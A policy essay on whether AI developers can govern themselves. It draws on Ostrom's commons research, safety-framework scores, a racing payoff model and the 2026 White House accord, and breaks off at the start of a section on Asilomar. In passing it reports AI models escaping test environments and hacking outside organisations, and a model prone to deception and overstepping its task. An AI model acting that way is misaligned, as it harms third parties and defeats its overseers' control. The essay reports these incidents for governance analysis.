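# Self-governance in AI development: what it means and whether builders can be relied on to govern themselves

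## What self-governance means, and how governing differs from building

Self-governance in AI development means that the people and organisations that build advanced AI systems also make the rules they build under, check whether anyone breaks them, and enforce them. It can cover a single company, an industry or a looser community. The term does not refer to AI systems governing themselves.

The people involved form a loose movement centred on the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The movement also includes safety researchers, some of whom work for the developers and others for universities, nonprofits and government institutes; philanthropic funders, who pay for much of the research done outside the companies; campaigners, who press companies and legislators for tighter rules; and open-model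 communities, which build models together and let anyone download them.

In AI, the people who make the product and the people who worry about it overlap more than in most industries. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building such a system first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its mission, calls this the stop-and-assist commitment. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave safety as their reason. So some of the people who would ordinarily demand rules from outside work at the companies, where they have the authority to write the rules and a financial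 stake in the company that must follow them. Whether that makes the rules more or less trustworthy is in dispute. Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the profit motive.

### From one company to a whole industry

The simplest form of self-governance is restraint by one company. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI made the decision alone.

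In industry self-regulation, competing firms agree on shared rules or set up a shared body. The usual example is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, says that in this form the participating firms set the standards, and enforcement relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. The paper excludes any arrangement with an independent certifier, but presents this as a choice of definition, since an industry could pay for accredited laboratories and auditors. Joint pledges by several companies, from the White House commitments of 2023 to the White House accord of 2026, also count as industry self-regulation.

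Under supervised self-regulation, a government must approve the industry's rules and can overrule the body that applies them. American securities dealers are regulated this way. The closest example in AI is the European Union's AI Act, though it doesn't fully qualify because European AI companies have no body of their own that disciplines members. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete duties. Industry has a substantial part in writing both, while public authorities handle enforcement.

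Finally, a community can run a resource its members share. A group of Turkish fishers, described below, did this with a stretch of coast, and projects such as BigScience have tried something similar with an AI model.

State regulation differs from all of these because a legislature or agency writes the rules and officials enforce them. Companies can lobby, but they do not decide. In practice, company rules and state enforcement can be combined. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and the state can punish a company for breaching its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. In May 2026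 OpenAI (2026) published a document to align with the Californian and European requirements. It kept its older framework for practices that go further than the law, so only the commitments in the new document are backed by fines.

Some researchers would not count purely voluntary rules as governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves most voluntary industry commitments out of its survey on the ground that their issuers have no mandate to govern. This is sensible for a survey of official instruments but too strict as a general view, because some groups with little or no formal mandate have governed themselves quite well.

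### Ostrom's finding

The best evidence for this comes from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. *Reflections on the commons* (Ostrom, 1990), the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, starts with the standard argument that users will always ruin such a resource, and illustrates it with numbers.

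In a simple model, two herders share a meadow. If each grazes half of what the meadow can bear, each earns 10. If both graze as many animals as they like, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing. This is the free-rider problem, in which a person who benefits from others' restraint has no reason to show any. Many writers concluded that the only remedies were state control or private ownership.

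Ostrom thought both camps were claiming too much. Suppose a government agency fines overgrazers 2 units. If it never makes a mistake, both herders hold back. If it judges correctly only 70% of the time, it misses some overgrazers and fines some innocent herders. When one herder holds back, the other now gets 9.4 on average by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both herders therefore overgraze again and each loses 1.4, which is worse than having no agency. With these payoffs, the agency must be right more than 75% of the time to prevent overgrazing. Private ownership has problems too. If the rain falls on one half of the meadow this year and the other half next year, dividing the meadow can impoverish both herders, and migrating fish can't be fenced off at all.

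A third possibility is for the herders to write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. In the example, this is worth doing as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost stays below 10. Its main advantage is that people who use the same meadow every year know what it can bear and see what their neighbours are doing. Ostrom did not claim that this always works, since the herders may misjudge the meadow or their monitoring may break down.

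Her first field case was the coastal fishery at Alanya, in southern Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Only about half the fishers belonged to the local cooperative, but its members began experimenting with a lottery. Each September every eligible fisher drew a named site, and each day everyone moved one site to the east. In January, when the fish turned round, the boats started moving west instead. This rotation gave everyone an equal turn at the good sites. Mancha Cisneros, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, point out that the agreement was not legally binding and that the cooperative had no authority to make all the fishers obey it.

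From many cases like this Ostrom drew eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. Alanya fits most of them.

| Design principle, in plain words | What it looked like in Alanya |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | The fishers listed the participants and the named sites every September |
| The rules suit local conditions, and what people get matches what they put in | The rotation followed the migration of the fish |
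| Most people who live under the rules can help change them | The fishers adjusted the system over a decade of trial and error |
| The monitors are the users themselves, or answer to them | Whoever had a good site that day arrived early and caught any intruder |
| Penalties fit the offence and rise with it | Offenders faced social pressure or exclusion from later lotteries, and occasionally threats of violence |
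| People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | They did so at the local coffeehouse |
| Outside authorities let the group make its own rules | National law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements", and the mayor accepted the signed list |
| Where the resource is part of something larger, governance has several layers | This hardly applied to a single fishing ground |

The principles have held up fairly well. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 studies that had tested them and found good empirical support, though they also reworded several. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre Elinor Ostrom co-founded, adds that failed cases usually lack these features. It is less clear whether the principles work at larger scales, because Ostrom worked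 out many of her ideas in small, tight-knit communities, as the Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* observes.

### Which of these conditions AI development meets

Applying this to AI first requires identifying the shared resource. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy can all be held in common, and uses the eight principles to classify the groups that do so. This approach suits communities that pool these resources, but frontier developers mostly own theirs and use them to compete.

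Frontier developers do share exposure to each other's mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the industry by destroying public trust, with most of the harm falling on its competitors. On this view, public trust is a bit like the fish stock at Alanya, because any firm can use it up and none can protect its own share.

The group is small. Only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters to train frontier models, and Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in late 2025. But size may be the wrong measure. Ostrom discusses the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that what matters for groups of middling size is how noticeable each member's actions are.

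By that measure AI development does badly. In Alanya, a cheat ran straight into the person he was cheating. In AI development, outsiders can see a product launch but not a training run, or what a company does with a model before launch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what inspectors would need to police an agreement that restricts certain research. One of its proposals is for AI tools to screen the code of high-risk organisations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. Even then, the paper concedes, it would be hard for inspectors to verify that the right review happens every time. Developers can also lose track of their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise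 that its own models were responsible.

The boundaries are partly clear. The cost of computing keeps the number of frontier developers low. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run and alter the model, so the restraint of many more people matters. It is also impossible to say how much a given accident would reduce public trust.

The widest gap is probably over who makes the rules. At Alanya, the people who would suffer from a bad rule were mostly the people who wrote it. Most people whom a dangerous model could hurt do not work for a developer and have no vote in how one is run. Ostrom's theory explains how members of a group can stop harming each other, but it helps much less when they could all gain at the expense of outsiders. Garrido-Merchán argues that collective choice is what most sharply separates a commons from a firm,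 where the owners set the rules. By that test, a safety policy that a company writes for itself is ordinary corporate management, however good the policy is.

There is also little time for trial and error. The Alanya fishers needed more than ten years of it, and Ostrom warns that change can happen too quickly for a group to adapt. Stelling and colleagues add that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from the first accident. Ostrom's work shows that state control and private ownership are not the only options, and it gives a useful list of what to look for. But the good record of fisheries and irrigation systems does not automatically transfer to AI companies.

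### Building and governing

Governing AI is different from making AI safe, though the two are easy to confuse. If a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with making a dangerous virus, it is building rather than governing. The training improves the model's behavior but doesn't limit what the company does next. The company could train the refusals away next week.

Now suppose the company adopts a rule that the model can't be released until someone other than the product lead approves it. This is governing, because the rule lets one person say no to another while leaving the model unchanged. It matters that the approver is someone else, because the product lead wants the launch to happen and would be approving their own project.

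OpenAI's documents cover both building and governing. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a sealed-off environment), safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. These are ways of building and running a system safely. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Under this framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The power to stop a release lies with the leadership and a committee of the board. OpenAI (2025) reported before that year's Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for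 a delay twice.

Some activities are harder to classify as governing or building, chiefly safety testing. A test is part of governance only if its result can stop something. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on alignment tests: it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its task. OpenAI then dropped the release, so those tests were part of governance. Before the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI had information that did not lead to a halt. According to Not For Private Gain, its responders connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a particular evaluation on June 27, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Tests that every model passes are harder to judge. They may be a real barrier that no model has yet hit or only a formality, and outsiders can't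 tell which until a model fails.

Technical controls can also make it unclear who is being governed. A filter that blocks certain requests governs the customers but not the company, whose engineers can switch it off. If switching it off requires the consent of someone who is free to refuse, the company has bound itself as well.

A written policy also isn't governance just because it is called a framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. For steps as serious as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says only that it may consider a pause can decline to pause without breaking its promise. The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than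 its documents suggest, but they show how little many of the frameworks commit companies to.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Five questions help distinguish a binding arrangement from a statement of good intentions: who wrote the rule, who checks it, what the penalty is for breaking it, who can change it, and what outside power backs it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives discouraging answers to nearly all of these questions for AI companies' voluntary commitments.

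Who wrote the rule matters because the writer also decides what counts as a danger. In the commitments examined in that paper, the companies defined the risks and chose the criteria for judging them. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all their standards fall together. Still, rules written by insiders are not always worse. Ostrom doubted that officials could have mapped the Alanya fishing sites without fishing there for a long time, and AI developers likewise know things about their models that no official does.

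Rules also need someone to check that they are followed, and that person needs a reason to report violations. The Alanya fishers had a reason, because anyone who cheated was taking their fish. An employee who checks an employer's work has much less reason to speak up, so the company has to structure the job to make the checker independent. Few companies have done this. In the study of twelve frameworks, seven scored zero on internal audit.

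When a rule hurts a company's interests, whether it is worth keeping depends on the consequences of breaking it. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the stake that OpenAI's nonprofit holds in the company, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. Penalties can also backfire, because if the state fines companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. The coalition argues that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law is weaker than its older, voluntary one. For example, the older document has OpenAI working with outside parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

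A policy does not really bind a company that can rewrite it on its own on the day it would stop a launch. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell sensible updates from backsliding without a log of changes. Some flexibility is necessary. At Alanya, the numbers of boats and sites changed from year to year, but the fishers had to agree on the new list together, and no one could amend it alone.

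That leaves outside power, and even the Alanya fishers had some behind them. They left their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarmes, although the gendarmes were unlikely to enforce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* holds that no institution can compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a release. Jackson concludes that, in practice, the public has to rely on the good intentions of companies with strong reasons to be reckless. That is broadly right for voluntary pledges but a little too bleak as a description of every developer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it. One was that the board's safety committee could stop the company from releasing a model.

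## The arguments for and against letting builders govern themselves

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Self-governance was Washington's response after AI companies disclosed over the summer that their models had hacked outside organisations. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to test them and a board committee to review the results. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But each company mostly polices itself under these terms, unlike at Alanya.

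### Three positions that are easy to confuse

Some people think self-governance is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as if it had achieved its goal and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Many founders and investors agree, though not always because of safety. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (ABC News, 2026) reports that speakers at events in San Francisco expected the hands-off approach to raise profits for companies selling AI-powered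 defence systems.

Others think self-governance is a useful stage before law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following it.

A third group thinks self-governance is a harmful substitute for law. Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting the manifestos of technology executives, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that letting the AI industry shape its own regulation is a mistake even if its leaders mean well. He believes Amodei is sincere but still doesn't want him to have so much power.

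Many critics don't go as far as Karpf. David Robinson, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, told the Associated Press that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". Someone can believe that and still want companies to restrain themselves as much as possible until such law exists.

### Knowledge, speed and missing laws

The simplest argument for self-governance is that builders know their systems best. An agency that sees only a model's published outputs and the company's reports can classify a harm afterwards, but it can't examine the process that caused it. Even *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026), which argues against self-governance on philosophical grounds, accepts that serious oversight needs deep access to the model and that only the developer has it at present.

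Sawaf replies that outsiders can have access too. Bank supervisors, drug regulators and financial auditors all examine organisations from the inside without belonging to them. Builders have the best access, but they may not know what their systems are doing unless they check. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and nobody had noticed the intrusions at the time.

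Self-governance is also faster, since a company can rewrite its safety policy in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to pass a bill. Robinson says the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", and Amodei worried in June 2026 that early policy measures were at least a year behind the technology.

A company can loosen its own rules as quickly as it can tighten them, and some have. Legislatures can partly make up for the slowness of lawmaking by putting the basic duty in a statute and leaving the technical details to a body that can update them. Europe's codes of practice for AI work roughly this way. The pace of AI is therefore a good reason to let experts, including those who work for developers, fill in the details, but a weaker reason to give developers the final say.

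A third argument for self-governance is that governments may not pass good laws, and where there is no law, the realistic alternative to a company's own rules may be no rules. In the United States, Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. His administration also cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation. ABC News concludes that the country is further from governing AI than it was a few years ago.

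Supporters of self-governance also worry about bad laws. The administration says a patchwork of state rules could stifle the industry. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation includes making models safer. A poorly designed law could therefore hinder safety work too.

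But the industry is partly responsible for the lack of law. In *Helen Toner*, Perrigo (2024) reports Toner's observation that most AI companies say they welcome regulation while their lobbyists increasingly oppose it. A company that helps defeat a bill can hardly cite the missing law as a reason to trust its own rules. This charge doesn't apply equally to every company, since Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws without replacing them with federal law. There is also more law available than the argument assumes. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

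### The race to the top

The most ambitious argument for self-governance is that good practice spreads. Amodei calls this the race to the top, meaning that one company can show a responsible practice is workable and market-like forces will then push its rivals to adopt it. The term does not refer to rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, which he calls X, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei then asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

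Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it. Rivals can also copy safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better when companies publish detailed risk analyses.

Competition for staff could plausibly push AI companies to adopt safety practices, because they compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. This pressure requires neither a law nor an agreement between competitors, but it works only for practices that candidates can see. A researcher comparing two offers can find out whether each company publishes its safety research, but would have much more trouble finding out how carefully each one investigates a strange result a week before a launch.

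Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, which is hard for others to check. Embedded evaluators may be a case of one developer's example influencing the industry. They are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's staff, models and processes. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and later that month the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. But the accord also followed months of alarming incidents, so Anthropic's example may not have made much difference.

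The best reply comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is pulling its rivals along in two races, one to the top on safety and the other to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the "top" is still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the gains in safety don't justify spurring on the race to superintelligence. He also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much they care about X, which would mislead the other companies. That seems a smaller problem, and he says the effects are usually good.

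Amodei concedes much of the point about speed, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. He defends Anthropic by pointing to its record, which he says includes many times it gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record shows that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests, and sometimes doesn't. Whether the race to the top has made AI safer overall depends on both how much it has sped up rivals and how much it has improved their conduct, and nobody has measured either.

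### Profit pressure

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley made the best-known argument against self-governance after leaving OpenAI's board. The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*, treat OpenAI as a favourable test because its founders had set out to put the public good ahead of profit. They conclude that "even with every advantage", self-governance mechanisms "will not suffice" (quoted in Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). If that is true of OpenAI, an ordinary company has even less chance of governing itself. Toner and McCauley argue that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", especially when the profit incentives are immense (quoted in Perrigo).

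Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, publicly rejected Toner and McCauley's account. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that no AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. If they are right, the crisis was mainly a breakdown of trust between a board and its chief executive, and it is weak evidence that profit overrides safety. Still, investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, and most of the employees had equity at stake. A board that cannot remove its chief executive under that kind of pressure would also struggle to enforce a costly safety rule.

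A different reply is that caution can be profitable. Customers avoid products they don't trust, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Basu reports that Altman planned to delay OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

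### The free-rider problem in numbers

Profit pressure can exist even when no one is greedy or careless. A simple model with two AI labs shows why. Each lab chooses to be careful or to go fast, and the table gives the payoffs, with lab A's first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. The same is true for B, so going fast always gains a lab 1 and lowers its rival's payoff by 2, twice as much. Both labs therefore go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer to be careful and get 3 each. The herders who shared a meadow faced the same problem.

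In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized an open letter that asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Sawaf recounts that none did. The model predicts this, since a lab that paused alone would have dropped from 2 to 1. Another explanation is possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the AI models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

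Now suppose that someone is checking. A lab that goes fast gets caught with probability *p* and pays a penalty *F*, so it expects to lose *pF*. Going fast is also dangerous. Each fast lab adds *r* to the probability of a disaster that costs every lab *D*, for example by destroying public trust in AI, so its own choice costs it another *rD* on average. The gain from going fast is still 1, so being careful pays when

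*pF* + *rD* ≥ 1.

Suppose each fast lab adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster (*r* = 0.02), and a disaster lowers each lab's payoff by 20 (*D* = 20). Going fast then adds *rD* = 0.4 to a lab's expected loss from disaster. This offsets less than half of the temptation, so both labs still go fast. The expected penalty must offset the remaining 0.6. If the checker catches a fast lab one time in four (*p* = 0.25), a lab is indifferent when the penalty is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, and does better by being careful when the penalty is higher.

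If going fast is worth $1 billion to a lab, the penalty has to be at least $2.4 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. With better checking, a smaller penalty would work. If auditors catch three fast labs in four, a penalty of 0.8 is enough. The only penalty for breaking a purely voluntary pledge is embarrassment.

The race to the top fits into the same model. Suppose careful labs attract recruits and customers worth *b*. Being careful is then worthwhile when *pF* + *rD* + *b* is at least 1, so with no penalty *b* would have to be at least 0.6. Amodei is in effect claiming that *b* is large, but not that it is large enough by itself, since he also asks for legislation.

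The model leaves out people outside the labs whom a disaster would hurt. If their loss were 1,000, each lab that went fast would impose an expected loss of 20 on them to gain 1 for itself, and the lab's own calculation would not change. The labs might also not want restraint. If both got 4 by going fast together, they would still have 3.2 each after allowing for the risk of disaster, more than the 3 they get by being careful, so they could agree to go fast. Self-governance can help labs escape a race they dislike, but it gives them no reason to slow down when racing benefits them both.

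Real labs are also unequal. If a lab would gain 3 by going fast, perhaps because it is about to overtake the leader, only a penalty of at least 10.4 would deter it. A lab that is running out of money may ignore any penalty because it could not pay one anyway.

A foreign lab exempt from the penalty loses only 0.4 by going fast, so it goes fast. A domestic lab facing a penalty above 2.4 still does better by being careful, but it gets 0.6 while its foreign rival gets 3.6. The domestic lab's government will be tempted to abolish the penalty. Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", and a president who believes that will not want to slow American companies down. Amodei proposes to address this through coordination between governments. He also says that some kinds of coordination between companies in democratic countries are legally difficult and need government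 support, so even companies that want to escape the race may not be free to do so alone.

### Grading their own work

The model depends on someone checking. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, object that AI companies usually check themselves. A developer evaluates its own models, decides which failures matter and chooses what to tell the public. They argue that the public learned about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered or confirmed what happened.

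Other industries have independent judges. Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, and drug companies don't decide whether their own trial results are good enough. Without an independent judge, Freedman and Hadfield point out, outsiders can't tell an AI company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. That is also a problem for the race to the top, which depends on customers and recruits being able to tell them apart. Freedman and Hadfield's remedy is a bill that would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks.

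In the companies' defense, they did disclose the incidents, and Freedman and Hadfield give them credit for it. Freedman and Hadfield also slightly overstate how much the public depends on voluntary disclosure, since victims and journalists can expose a company too. Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity, and Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. But victims notice only the harm that reaches them, and journalists depend on leaks, so neither is much help in finding a dangerous model that is still inside a company.

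Amodei proposes that evaluators embedded in AI companies check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of serious fines.

Karpf also worries about how evaluators would be paid. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees sitting beside them will eventually apply to work for the company. If they earn the same as those employees, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron, the client whose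 fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

This is a good objection to relying on embedded evaluators alone, but it is a little unfair to Amodei, who in the same essay asked governments to require them at other companies. He has since included them in his outline for legislation. Until a law passes, evaluators could still make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise. They could not impose a penalty, and a company that invited them in could ask them to leave.

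### Whether self-governance is governance at all

Sawaf makes a more radical objection. He argues that a company that judges itself is not governing at all, even badly, because governing means exercising authority over something, which requires two parties. Similarly, if a football team referees its own match, nobody is refereeing it.

This is not true of every activity, since a selfie is still a photograph and a self-driving car still drives. Sawaf answers that photography and driving produce the same result whoever does them, whereas refereeing, licensing and auditing produce a judgement, which is worth something only if it comes from someone else. He separates capability from legitimacy. Even if a company's internal checks caught every harmful output, an outsider would have no independent way to verify this. He therefore thinks stricter commitments and better internal reviews cannot repair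 self-governance, because the company would still be judging itself.

He adds that an adequate arrangement must cope with the whole range of potential harms from AI, from a user believing a false answer, through deliberate misuse, to an AI system taking serious action that nobody authorised. Success with small harms does not make up for failure with large ones. Company safety frameworks fail this test because they depend on the developer's cooperation, which becomes less reliable as the stakes rise.

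Sawaf is right that a company can't certify its own honesty, but his argument is weaker against a group whose members judge each other than against a single company or model that judges itself. In Alanya, the fisher whose site had been taken decided whether the man who took it had cheated. Similarly, Sawaf lists doctors and lawyers among the professions that outside bodies license, but many of those bodies consist largely of doctors and lawyers. The judge has to be independent of the person being judged, but not necessarily of the whole profession. Industry self-regulation could meet that requirement if the shared body were really free to rule against its members.

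The practical test also gives no reason to prefer state regulation to self-governance if every existing arrangement fails it. By Sawaf's account, the European Union's AI Act fails because regulators still learn about AI systems through the developers' own reports, and a stricter law would have the same problem. Sawaf proposes an independent layer of software between an AI system and its users that would check everything passing in either direction and apply rules set by public authorities. He has yet to test it in practice, and it would not settle whether a company should train a dangerous model.

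### Who agreed to this?

One objection to self-governance is that the people affected by a company's decisions never chose it to make them. This applies even to an honest company that follows all its own rules. After the OpenAI crisis, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas argued in IAI's *We need to democratize AI* that accountability is key to legitimacy, and found it alarming that the public was at the mercy of four board members who had barely explained themselves. The objection would hold even if the four had made the right decision.

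Landemore and Tasioulas call state regulation sluggish and put more hope in a form of corporate governance that could better claim to represent humanity's interests. So the demand for consent favours whichever arrangement gives the affected people some real control, whether that is regulation or self-governance.

Defenders of the White House accord could reply that Americans did consent, indirectly, because an elected president approved it. This argument has some force, since voters can punish a president who trusts the wrong companies but can't vote out a company's board. But the accord is a 308-word document that Trump called only "morally binding", and Congress did not vote on it. People in other countries, whom the same models could hurt, had no vote. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how AI is used, and gives this as one reason to slow down, since public deliberation takes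 time. On that view, a company's own rules are at best provisional until the public decides what it wants.

### Do pledges delay the law?

The last objection is that voluntary pledges make good laws less likely. Sawaf cites work by the scholars Elettra Bietti and Ben Wagner on companies that use the language of ethics for show, or to escape regulation. A pledge lets legislators believe that someone is already dealing with the problem, and lets companies argue that a law would only duplicate what they do. Yet a pledge can require companies to do very little that is new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the actions in the White House accord.

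However, the accord probably did not displace a federal law. On the day he signed it, Trump said his government would not support guardrails on AI, so without the accord the White House would probably have done nothing. The accord could still do harm by taking pressure off Congress, which Trump does not completely control, and Sacks's declaration of success looks designed to do that.

Pledges can also become laws. Several companies had written safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 made them a legal requirement. According to the accord, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Legislators can learn from a voluntary trial which rules are workable, and a company that already follows a rule has less reason to fight it.

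Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. It probably would, but a rule can help one company and still be good for the public. Amodei also asks for some things that would expose Anthropic to more risk, which a company seeking only a law that suited it would not do. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits.

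Whether a voluntary pledge is a stage before law or a substitute for it may depend on what the company does once a bill exists. A company that treats its pledge as a stage before law should support a bill that makes the pledge binding, even if the bill also lets someone else decide whether the company has kept it.

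## Biologists and recombinant DNA: the 1975 Asilomar conference

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain genetic experiments. No law required a pause, and the experiments had not hurt anyone. Two years later, this voluntary pledge led to US government rules for the research, based largely on what the scientists had worked out among themselves.

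The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies and can use it to make proteins. Microbes now make insulin this way.

### The letter and the moratorium

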